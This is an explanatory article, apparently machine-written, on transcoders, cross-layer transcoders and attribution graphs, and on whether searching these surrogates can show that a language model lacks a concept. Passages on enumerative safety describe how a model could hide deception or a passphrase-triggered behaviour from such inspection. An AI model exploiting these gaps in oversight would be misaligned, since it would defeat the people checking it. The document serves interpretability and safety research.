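# Sparse surrogate models between network layers, and whether they can show that a network lacks a concept

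## Layers, concepts and what it means for a network to lack one

A sparse surrogate model is a readable approximation of one part of a neural network. Researchers run a trained network on a large body of text, record the numbers that enter and leave that part, and train a second model to predict its outputs from its inputs. The second model has far more internal units than the original part has dimensions. It is sparse, meaning only a few of those units are active on any one input, and people can often tell what a unit responds to. The main example is the transcoder, which approximates one type of block inside a language model. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output.

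People can also search a surrogate for a concept such as "London borough" by looking for a unit that becomes active on Camden, Hackney and Southwark. Finding such a unit is fairly good evidence that the language model represents something like that concept. If the search finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the concept or the search may have missed it, and "has the concept" can itself mean several things.

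### Inside a transformer

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. In a transformer, the dominant design, that vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. The activations of any part of the network are the values it computes for a given input.

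Two blocks in each layer do the adding. The attention block carries information between positions: at the token "Hackney" it computes a weight for each earlier token and adds in a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $h$ is the incoming vector, the $W$s and $b$s are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ are the block's neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

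$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

with $h_0$ the token's starting vector and some rescaling steps omitted. MLP blocks often do the looking-up of facts, so the information that Hackney is a borough plausibly enters through an MLP term. Attention can then carry it to other positions. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so it covers the MLP terms of this sum and none of the attention terms.

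### Directions and superposition

In some image networks, many neurons each respond to one thing, such as curves. This seems to be rare in language models, where neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity.

Researchers usually explain how a network represents concepts with two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. Adding some of that direction to an activation shifts the network's behaviour towards the concept, and projecting an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The superposition hypothesis is that a layer holds more of these directions than it has dimensions. The directions therefore cannot all be at right angles, so reading one picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm as long as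 few directions are in use at once.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example in which five feature directions lie in a plane and form a regular pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, projecting onto direction 1 gives $1+\cos 72^\circ \approx 1.31$ instead of 1, which is a mild error. The error is larger when features 1 and 3 are active, because their directions are 144° apart. Projecting onto direction 1 then gives $1+\cos 144^\circ \approx 0.19$, so feature 1 looks almost absent. Projecting onto direction 2 gives $2\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.62$, so feature 2 looks present even though it is inactive. Layers with thousands of dimensions allow much smaller overlaps, but they have the same kind of problem.

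Networks can learn such arrangements on their own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze $n$ features through $m$ dimensions, with $m<n$, and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each feature was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and some features counted more than others in the training loss. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and $S=0$, the network kept only the five features that counted most. As features became rarer, it kept more than five, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more elaborate arrangements, while a version without the ReLU never kept more than five.

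A toy network of this kind lacks feature $i$ exactly when the $i$-th column of $W$ has length zero. Nobody can run that check on a language model, because nobody has the list of features to check.

It is less certain how much of this holds for large models. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which extracted readable units from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the toy results show that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations". Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the features do not outnumber the neurons, and they note that the sparse methods meant to undo superposition can find readable units even where there is no superposition.

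The linear hypothesis has a weak form, in which some concepts are directions, and a strong form, in which all of them are. The weak form has good support, since simple classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and edits along a single direction change behaviour in the expected way. Barez and colleagues challenge the strong form with examples of algorithmic representations that depend on nonlinear transformations, and features that span several interacting subspaces. Work by Engels and others on multidimensional features led Olah to re-examine, in *What is a Linear Representation?*, what the hypothesis had meant.

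Superposition can be nonlinear. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates features that a linear decoder can recover from those that need a nonlinear one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether some linear decoder reaches $R^2 \ge 1-\varepsilon$ for the feature, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed tolerance and $R^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the decoder explains. If only a nonlinear decoder reaches this threshold, the network holds the feature, but linear tools will recover it poorly.

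### Concept, feature and latent

A concept is a property that people can name and test for. "London borough" is a concept because anyone with a map can check whether a word names a borough.

A feature is a variable that the network itself represents, whether or not anybody has found it. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the concept and that the feature have a causal effect on behaviour. For example, a network has a borough feature if "Camden" and "Hackney" both shift its activations in a shared direction, and if a researcher who shifts the activations in that direction makes the network continue the text as if it were about a borough.

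A latent is one hidden unit of a surrogate. After training a surrogate, researchers might notice that latent 4,071 is active on Camden, Hackney and Southwark, and label it "London boroughs". Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also have latents. They are closely related to transcoders, but they reconstruct a set of activations from those same activations. Much of the evidence in this area comes from SAEs.

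Many papers use the word "feature" for latents as well. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) do so explicitly in *Position*, a paper on what SAEs are good for. Using one word for both obscures the fact that the network can have a borough feature for which the surrogate has no latent. A surrogate might also have a latent for boroughs when the network has only a feature for "London" and another for "unit of local government", which it combines as needed. One concept may also have several features. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

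### Four senses of absence

The statement "the network lacks concept C" can mean any of the following.

1. Label sense: no latent in the surrogate has the label C.
2. Probe sense: no linear probe, meaning a simple classifier that somebody trains on the activations, can read C.
3. Use sense: on the inputs that somebody tested, no computation in the network uses C.
4. Any-input sense: no input at all would make the network use C.

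Searching a surrogate can only show whether a concept is missing in the label sense, meaning that no latent has that label. Researchers made both the latents and the labels, which are not part of the network itself.

The probe sense concerns the activations themselves, and a surrogate loses some of the information in them. Peng and colleagues note that an SAE's reconstruction holds strictly less information than the original. They also describe a comparison by Kantamneni and others on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations of the same model, Gemma-2-9B. Those scores are specific to SAEs, but the limit on information also applies to transcoders. A transcoder computes its latents from the MLP block's input, so they cannot hold more about boroughs than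 that input does. A probe may therefore detect a concept even when a search for a latent with that label finds none.

A network can lack C in the use sense even when a linear probe can read C. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives the example of an image network with a dog-head detector. The layers just before the detector have units for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe can combine these to detect dog heads very accurately, although those layers have no dog-head feature. Conversely, a network's later nonlinear steps may use a concept that it stores in a form no linear probe can read. The four senses therefore don't form a strict logical order, though each covers more of the network's behaviour than the one before.

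To establish whether a network has C in the use sense, researchers have to remove or alter what they take to be C and see whether the output changes. This test works only under certain conditions, which Lin and Liu (2026) set out in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. For instance, the components under study must account for every causal pathway, and the removal must take out all the network's information about the concept. Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section stating such assumptions, though six discussed them in part.

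The any-input sense covers inputs that nobody has run. A network might, for example, use the borough concept only after a rare passphrase. If the passphrase never occurs in the surrogate's training text, nothing in training would lead the surrogate to learn a latent for what follows it, and a search on ordinary text will find nothing. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and they list checking for absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. That need seems real, but a surrogate trained and searched on a finite sample of text has much the same limitation as a behavioural test.

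### How a search can miss a concept

Suppose the network does use "London borough" and the search finds no such latent. Several things could have gone wrong.

- The surrogate has no latent for it. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which Leask and others inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. About a third of the larger SAE's latents captured something absent from the smaller one. Transcoders also have a fixed width, so the risk carries over to them, though the fraction may not.
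- Several latents share it. One responds to Camden in property listings and another to Hackney in election results, and nobody labels either of them "London borough".
- The label is wrong. There are too many latents to label by hand, so researchers commonly show a language model the texts on which a latent is most active and ask what they have in common. A borough latent can end up as "British place names". Elhage and colleagues describe toy neurons whose strongest activations nearly all came from one feature and whose weaker ones came from a mixture. If some latents behave the same way, a label based on the strongest examples will leave out the rest.
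- The concept sits in the surrogate error, which is the true activation minus the surrogate's prediction. Even a concept that has a latent can sit partly in the error, and a search of latents never looks there.
- A part of the network that the surrogate does not model carries it. Attention is the obvious case for a transcoder.
- No input in the search triggers it.

### Enumerative safety

Whether a network lacks a concept matters little for London boroughs, but it matters for concepts such as deception because of a safety proposal that Elhage and colleagues made in 2022. If researchers could identify every feature of a network, they could go through the list and make claims about the whole network, including that it has no harmful circuits of certain kinds. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that produces some behaviour. This plan is known as enumerative safety. Olah finds it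 appealing because safety calls for claims like "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution of inputs. A complete set of features would offer "a hook to enumerate over", though he also calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

Elhage and colleagues say in a note that a model that has to represent the world will represent bad behaviour too, so even with the full list of latents, the absence of a deception feature is not quite the thing to look for. They suggest a subtler claim, that the deception features take no part in certain circuits. A list of labelled latents does not settle this claim, because it does not show how the network uses them.

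The plan also depends on several assumptions. The first is that the strong linear hypothesis holds, or nearly holds, which the doubts about linearity make less certain. The list that a sparse surrogate produces can't be complete without this assumption, because the surrogate represents what it predicts as a sum of directions.

The list must also be complete, and researchers have no independent count of a language model's features to check it against. Completeness matters far more for claims of absence than for other uses of the same tools. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially good at finding concepts nobody had thought to specify, and an incomplete list can still serve that purpose well. It cannot show that a network lacks a concept, however, because that concept may be among the missing entries.

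Someone must then be able to judge each entry, which may be difficult because, as Barez and colleagues allow, some concepts may have no natural human description. For example, the carry digit in an internal addition could be a useful variable for the network but hard to recognise from the texts that activate it.

The list of concepts should depend on the network and not on the method that produced it. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that the same SAE can extract very different concepts from the same data when only the random seed changes. They give an example of how the data can fail to determine the concepts. Two outcomes, $u$ and $v$, each occur half the time. One explanation has a concept $a$, present three quarters of the time, which produces $u$ with probability 2/3 and $v$ with probability 1/3, and a concept $b$,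 present the remaining quarter, which always produces $v$. Another has two equally common concepts, $c$ and $d$, which always produce $u$ and $v$ respectively. Both fit the data exactly. When $v$ occurs, $a$ and $b$ are equally likely under the first explanation, while $d$ is certain under the second.

Finally, the danger has to exist as a feature. Barez and colleagues mention an argument that features do not always exist as explicit objects and may instead emerge from the circuits beneath them. A program can sort a list without any variable that means "sorting", because the sorting results from how its steps fit together. If a network deceived people in a similar way, someone could check every feature on a complete list and find nothing wrong.

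## How layer-to-layer surrogates are built and trained

Several choices in training a surrogate affect which concepts, such as "London borough", get a latent. The basic design comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). Others had already proposed transcoders, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore them in depth, on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Later transcoders mostly keep this encoder and decoder design but use a different method to make the latents sparse.

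### Collecting activations

A transcoder is trained on one pair of vectors per token, the vector $x$ that enters an MLP block and the vector $y$ that leaves it. Training requires no labels, and the network's own weights stay fixed.

Most groups keep a small buffer of training data and refill it as training goes on, because the full dataset takes up so much storage. In a joint report by several laboratories on replicating this kind of work, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors estimated that the data for one billion tokens from all layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model would take more than 130 terabytes. Groups usually shuffle the tokens too, though it is unclear how much this helps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) got much worse results without shuffling, while Lindsey and colleagues saw little effect on the finished surrogate.

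The choice of text matters more for absence claims. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base on pre-training text, written-out reasoning and instruction-following examples, in the ratio 5:2:1. They discarded any token whose activation at some layer was more than 20 times the batch average. These were mostly the first tokens of sequences. The training data therefore lacks concepts that the network uses only at such tokens, just as it lacks concepts that depend on a passphrase that never appears in the text.

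### The transcoder

A transcoder has one hidden layer:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ and the prediction $\hat y$ have $d$ numbers each, while $z$ has one number per latent, and there are far more than $d$ latents. Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$, which determines how active the latent is. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, which the surrogate multiplies by that activity and adds to the prediction. Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU for $\sigma$ and minimised

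$$\lVert y-\hat y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

The first term is the squared surrogate error. The second is an L1 penalty on total activity. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser latents and a worse fit.

An SAE can have the same equations as a transcoder, but its target is its own input $x$ instead of $y$. In *DifFRACT*, a study of image generators, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained SAEs and transcoders with identical architectures, differing only in this target. The transcoders matched or slightly outperformed the SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity and fit.

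The change of target affects what a search can find. An SAE on the residual stream is trained to reconstruct everything in that stream, whether or not the next block uses it, while a transcoder is trained to predict only what its MLP block adds. Suppose the borough concept is already in the residual stream at layer 12, and that layer's MLP block does nothing with it. A borough latent would then not lower the layer-12 transcoder's loss, so its absence would be unsurprising even though a probe could detect the concept at that point.

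Transcoders have an advantage over SAEs when researchers want to trace a computation. An SAE latent after an MLP block typically depends on a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its connection to earlier latents changes from input to input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ at the same token is

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j),$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of $i$ and $e_j$ the encoder vector of $j$. The dot product is the same for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same idea to the model's token vectors. For one latent in the first MLP block of GPT2-small, the tokens with the highest scores included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a latent for Polish and similar surnames. They could see this from the weights alone, without running any text.

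### A forward pass by hand

In one example, a network has $d=2$ and a transcoder with four latents, A to D. Latent A responds to London boroughs. At the token "Hackney", the MLP block receives $x=(2,\,1)$ and outputs $y=(1.2,\,1.4)$. The vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is zero.

| Latent | Encoder vector | Encoder bias | Before ReLU | Activation | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0, 1) |
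| B | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| C | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (2, 0) |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The prediction is $1.5\,(0,1)+0.5\,(2,0)=(1,\,1.5)$. The surrogate error is $(0.2,\,-0.1)$, and its squared length is 0.05. With $\lambda=0.01$, the penalty adds $0.01\times 2=0.02$, so the loss at this token is 0.07. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the average loss over many tokens.

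### Keeping the latents sparse

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, which makes latents activate too weakly or not at all. Suppose one latent with a decoder vector of length 1 would fit the output best at activation $s$. With the penalty, the best activation is the $a$ that minimises $(s-a)^2+\lambda a$, which is $s-\lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. Cunningham and Conerly, in *Comparing TopK and Gated SAEs to standard SAEs*, attribute the reported gains of several newer SAE designs mainly to reduced shrinkage. The calculation is the same for transcoders because their loss has the same form.

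TopK removes the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token, setting the rest to zero. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) uses it for transcoders, with $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128. This gives exact control of sparsity, but whether a latent is kept depends on how large the others are. In the worked example, $k=1$ would remove latent C, although C supplies the whole first coordinate of the prediction. With $k=32$, a concept whose latent ranks 33rd at some token is missing from the surrogate's representation of that token.

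JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. Anthropic's 2025 recipe combines it with the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert d_i\rVert\, z_i\right),$$

where $\lVert d_i\rVert$ is the length of the decoder vector. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then flattens out at 1, so the sum comes close to counting the active latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use $c=4$. In the worked example latent A would then contribute $\tanh(6)$ and latent C $\tanh(4)$, both above 0.999. Weakening an already strong latent saves almost nothing, so there is little shrinkage. The threshold itself is a sudden step, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, and trainers substitute an approximate gradient near the step. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues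 (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use JumpReLU with a different penalty, the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target number.

The best method isn't settled. Lindsey and colleagues got their best cross-layer results on GPT-2 with JumpReLU, but found that it needs more tuning than TopK. Zhuo and colleagues found JumpReLU clearly worse on Qwen3-8B-Base. It left 32.2% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained with 452 active latents per token, while their own version of TopK left 27.1% unexplained with 360. However, they used the squared-distance penalty, so they didn't test the tanh recipe.

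Their comparison also turned up two problems that matter for searches. JumpReLU left 41.2% of latents dead, meaning inactive over roughly the last 8 million training tokens, while the TopK variants left about 3%. A surrogate's nominal width can therefore greatly overstate how many concepts it has room for. (A working latent for a very rare concept could also count as dead by this definition.)

The other problem came from a variant called BatchTopK, which shares one budget of active latents across a whole batch of tokens. When someone later runs the surrogate on a single text, that batch is missing, so each latent needs a fixed threshold. The estimated thresholds were too high, especially for rare latents, and the average number of active latents fell from 360 to 289. Someone searching such a surrogate for a rare concept could miss it even though it has a latent.

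### Skip transcoders

A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output:

$$\hat y = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Paulo and colleagues introduced the linear skip path because only a few latents are active at a time, and a few latents can produce only a low-rank linear map. Approximating an MLP block's behaviour around a given input may require a map of much higher rank. The skip path models the linear part, so the latents can model the rest.

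Skip transcoders fit better than plain ones. In the small model Pythia-160M, replacing an MLP block's output with a plain transcoder's prediction raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23%. A skip transcoder raised it by 0.73% and an SAE by 1.10%, all with 32 active latents. The skip transcoder's latents scored about as well as the plain one's on automated interpretability tests.

A surrogate can fit better without its latents explaining more. Lindsey and colleagues found that skip paths lowered the surrogate error on GPT-2 but did not increase the share of the traced computation that ran through latents. They suspect that the skip path also passes along errors from earlier layers. In contrast, McDougall and colleagues report that on Gemma 3 1B, surrogates with skip paths needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence on the output, but they show this for only one prompt.

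A search through the latents can also miss what the skip path does, because $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ has no latents or labels. If an MLP block handles the borough concept in a purely linear way, for example by copying it from one direction to another, the skip path can reproduce that step without a borough latent.

### Cross-layer transcoders

When a network builds up one feature over several layers, per-layer transcoders contain near-duplicates of it, because each is trained separately. McDougall and colleagues had to filter out latents that represented more or less the same concept at different layers when they combined latents from single-layer models to initialise a multi-layer one.

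In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads from one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With $z^{\ell}$ for the latents that read at layer $\ell$, the prediction is

$$z^{\ell}=\sigma\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,z^{\ell'} .$$

The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers, plus a sparsity penalty on all latents:

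$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert y^{\ell}-\hat y^{\ell}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_i\tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert d_i^{\ell}\rVert\,z_i^{\ell}\right).$$

Here $d_i^{\ell}$ is all of a latent's decoder vectors concatenated. The layers have to be trained jointly, because a latent at layer 3 affects the error at layer 3 and every layer above it.

Most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders. Ameisen and colleagues worked with an 18-layer research model whose first layer has no MLP block, which leaves 17 layers to predict. Per-layer transcoders need 17 decoder matrices. A CLT needs 17 for the latents at the first of these layers, 16 for those at the next, and so on, for a total of $17\times 18/2=153$. Both use 17 encoders.

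For that model they trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents in total, and the largest run used about 3 billion tokens. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku they trained CLTs with 300,000 to 30 million latents, and the largest run used about 16 billion tokens. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for the open model Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip, and one with 5 million latents for the 9B version about 3,800 hours. They found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same amount of training compute, because a CLT needs fewer latents to reach the same performance.

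Zhuo and colleagues changed how a CLT divides its active latents among layers. Ordinary TopK would allow 10 active latents in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. They instead pooled the latents of all layers and kept the 360 with the highest scores, where a latent's score is its activation times the combined length of its decoder vectors. After training, layer 16 had about 14 active latents per token and layer 36 had fewer than one, partly because latents from earlier layers already supplied much of the last layers' output.

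A search for a concept in a CLT like this therefore has to cover all earlier layers as well, because searching only the last layers will turn up few latents of any kind. Direct links to distant layers also let a CLT represent several steps of computation as one.

### From surrogate to replacement model

A replacement model is the original network with all its MLP blocks swapped for surrogates. Attention still runs as usual. Each surrogate receives the slightly wrong output of those before it, a kind of input it was not trained on, and the errors build up.

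Ameisen and colleagues compared the replacement model with the original 18-layer model on prompts where the original predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest CLT, the replacement model's top choice matched the original's on half of these prompts. On the other half, it did not produce the behaviour that the latents were supposed to explain.

To study a particular prompt they therefore build a local replacement model, as follows.

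1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its attention weights, the denominators in its normalisation steps and the output of every MLP block.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with surrogates.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their recorded values.
4. At each layer and token, add the surrogate error $e=y-\hat y$ to the surrogate's prediction.

The local replacement model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original network on this prompt, because step 4 ensures that $\hat y+(y-\hat y)=y$ whatever $\hat y$ is. Even a surrogate with random weights would match, so the match is no evidence that anyone has understood the network. Ameisen and colleagues note that it does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. To compare mechanisms, researchers have to change something, such as the activation of a latent, and see whether the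 two models respond alike. The degree of agreement is called mechanistic faithfulness. During such a change, the error term stays at its recorded value, whereas the MLP blocks in the original network recompute their outputs.

### Attribution graphs and error nodes

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the local replacement model produces an output. It has a node for each prompt token, each active latent and the score of each candidate next token, plus an error node for the surrogate's error at each layer and token. An edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. With attention and normalisation frozen, these contributions are linear, so the edges into a latent add up to its value before the nonlinearity, apart from any constant bias.

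The worked example shows how an error node contributes to a latent in the next layer. Suppose that latent has the encoder vector $(0.5,\,2)$, ignoring attention, normalisation and the rest of the residual stream. Latent A contributes $1.5\times 2=3$, latent C contributes $0.5\times 1=0.5$, and the error node contributes $(0.2,-0.1)\cdot(0.5,2)=-0.1$, for a total of 3.4.

If we delete latent A, the surrogate has no latent for boroughs. The prediction drops to $(1,\,0)$ and the error grows to $(0.2,\,1.4)$. Latent C still contributes 0.5 and the error node now contributes 2.9, so the total is still 3.4. The graph remains exact, but the borough concept has moved into the error node, which has no label. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so we can't use the graph to trace what produced their content. According to Lindsey and colleagues, error nodes are in many cases so prevalent that they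 prevent important circuits from being traced.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and keep roughly 80% of the influence on the output. The graph also records what information attention moved between tokens, but not why attention moved it. If a concept is missing from a graph, its latent may have been inactive on that prompt or been pruned, or the concept may have acted only by directing attention.

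### Open surrogates in 2026

Anthropic's surrogates for Claude are internal, so most outside researchers work with surrogates for open models. The largest set is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December for its Gemma 3 family. It covers the pre-trained and chat versions. For the chat versions, McDougall and colleagues continued training the surrogates on the models' own replies to users' prompts. The table below includes the other sets, most of which Shabalin and Piotrowski list.

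| Network | Type of surrogate | Width | Sparsity device | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Per-layer, with and without skip | 16k or 256k per layer | JumpReLU | McDougall and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | Cross-layer, with and without skip | 256k or 512k | JumpReLU | McDougall and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cross-layer | 16k per layer | JumpReLU | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
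| Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer | 32k per layer | JumpReLU | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer with skip | 131k per layer | TopK | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Per-layer | 32k or 131k per layer | TopK | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B to 14B | Per-layer | 164k per layer | JumpReLU | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-layer | 32k per layer in the main tests | TopK across layers | Zhuo and colleagues |

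Basic facts about these surrogates can be uncertain. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that the per-layer Qwen 3 transcoders use plain ReLU, not JumpReLU. None of the networks in the table has more than 27 billion parameters, and in the Gemma 3 family only the two smallest models have a CLT.

### Beyond text

The same method works on other transformers. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for FLUX.1, which generates an image by removing noise in several steps. The inputs to its MLPs change from step to step, so they gave each transcoder the step number as an extra input. Without the step number, the transcoders for the text half of the network had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents.

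Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, trained a CLT for ESM2, a six-layer model of protein sequences. Using all its latents, the CLT recovered 89% of ESM2's performance at recognising protein families and 82% at predicting the effects of mutations. For both figures, they held the attention outputs at their original values, because performance fell substantially when errors could also build up through attention.

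Chess is useful for testing surrogates because a program can check whether many concepts apply. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a small CLT on two layers of the chess model MAIA-3. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained TopK transcoders for the MLP blocks of Leela Chess Zero and sparse surrogates for its attention blocks. They wrote explicit rules for what some latents seemed to represent and tested them on sampled positions. A latent for "opponent's knight" matched its rule perfectly. Another seemed to mark the square from which the network's preferred move starts. When it was active, it was on the right square 88% of the time, but it was active on only 1.7% of such squares. Lin and colleagues attribute such low figures to one concept being split among several latents, each narrower than the rule.

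## How fidelity is scored and what the scores leave open

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate reproduces the network's activations or outputs. If a search of a surrogate finds no latent for London boroughs, a high fidelity score is evidence that the network lacks the concept only if a surrogate that accurate would have included it. That depends on what the score measures and what it averages over.

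### Variance in the activations

The most common score compares the surrogate error with the spread of the true activations. For an MLP output $y$ with $d$ coordinates, the fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat y\rVert_2^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}(y_j)}.$$

The average and the variances are computed over all tokens of a test text. Explained variance, or $R^2$, is $1-\mathrm{FVU}$. A surrogate that always predicted the average output would have an FVU of 1, and a worse one can score above 1. Dividing by the variance makes scores comparable across layers. Mazur and colleagues train their transcoders on essentially this ratio, because MLP outputs in their image generator differ in size by an order of magnitude between blocks.

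In the worked example at the token "Hackney", the squared error was 0.05. If the block's outputs had a total variance of 0.5 and every token had the same squared error, the FVU would be 0.10. Because the errors are squared, a token whose error vector is ten times as long as an ordinary token's adds as much to the FVU as a hundred ordinary tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% for their largest surrogate of the 18-layer research model, a CLT with 10 million latents, 88 of them active per token. Their largest surrogate for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an error of 21.7%, with 235 latents active per token. These figures are also averages over layers, so some layers may be much worse. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training CLTs, reports an explained variance of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, which is equivalent to an FVU of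 0.2 to 0.3.

FVU also depends on the test text. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a surrogate with no error on its training distribution might have learned a different function from the network's and make large errors on other kinds of input.

### Loss, divergence and top tokens

Other scores put the surrogate into the network and look at the next-token predictions. One is the share of loss recovered,

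$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}}-L_{\mathrm{sur}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}}-L_{\mathrm{orig}}}.$$

Each $L$ is a prediction loss, the average of $-\log p$ over tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. $L_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the loss of the original network, $L_{\mathrm{sur}}$ the loss with the surrogate in place, and $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ the loss when the replaced blocks output only zeros. A score of 1 means that the surrogate did not increase the average loss, and 0 means that the loss was as high as with the blocks deleted.

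Deleting blocks can do so much damage that a mediocre surrogate looks good by comparison. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer language model whose loss is 2.71. Suppose that deleting its MLP blocks raised the loss to 5.0. A replacement with a loss of 2.84 would then undo 94% of that increase. They also use a stricter measure, the share of the original model's training compute that was needed to reach the same loss. A loss of 2.84 corresponds to only 27%, and even 2.72 corresponds to only 82%. These losses come from their own method, which splits the network's weights into parts and trains no surrogate, but the conversion depends only on the loss. They cite an earlier result of 10% for an SAE with 16 million latents at a single layer of GPT-4.

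The loss compares predictions with the text, so a surrogate that makes some predictions worse and others luckily better can leave it unchanged. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the modified network with the original instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Here $p(v)$ is the original network's probability for token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the probability with the surrogate in place. The sum covers the whole vocabulary at one position, and researchers then average over positions. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical at every position.

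The share of matching top tokens is simpler. Over $N$ positions it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v p_n(v)=\arg\max_v q_n(v)\right],$$

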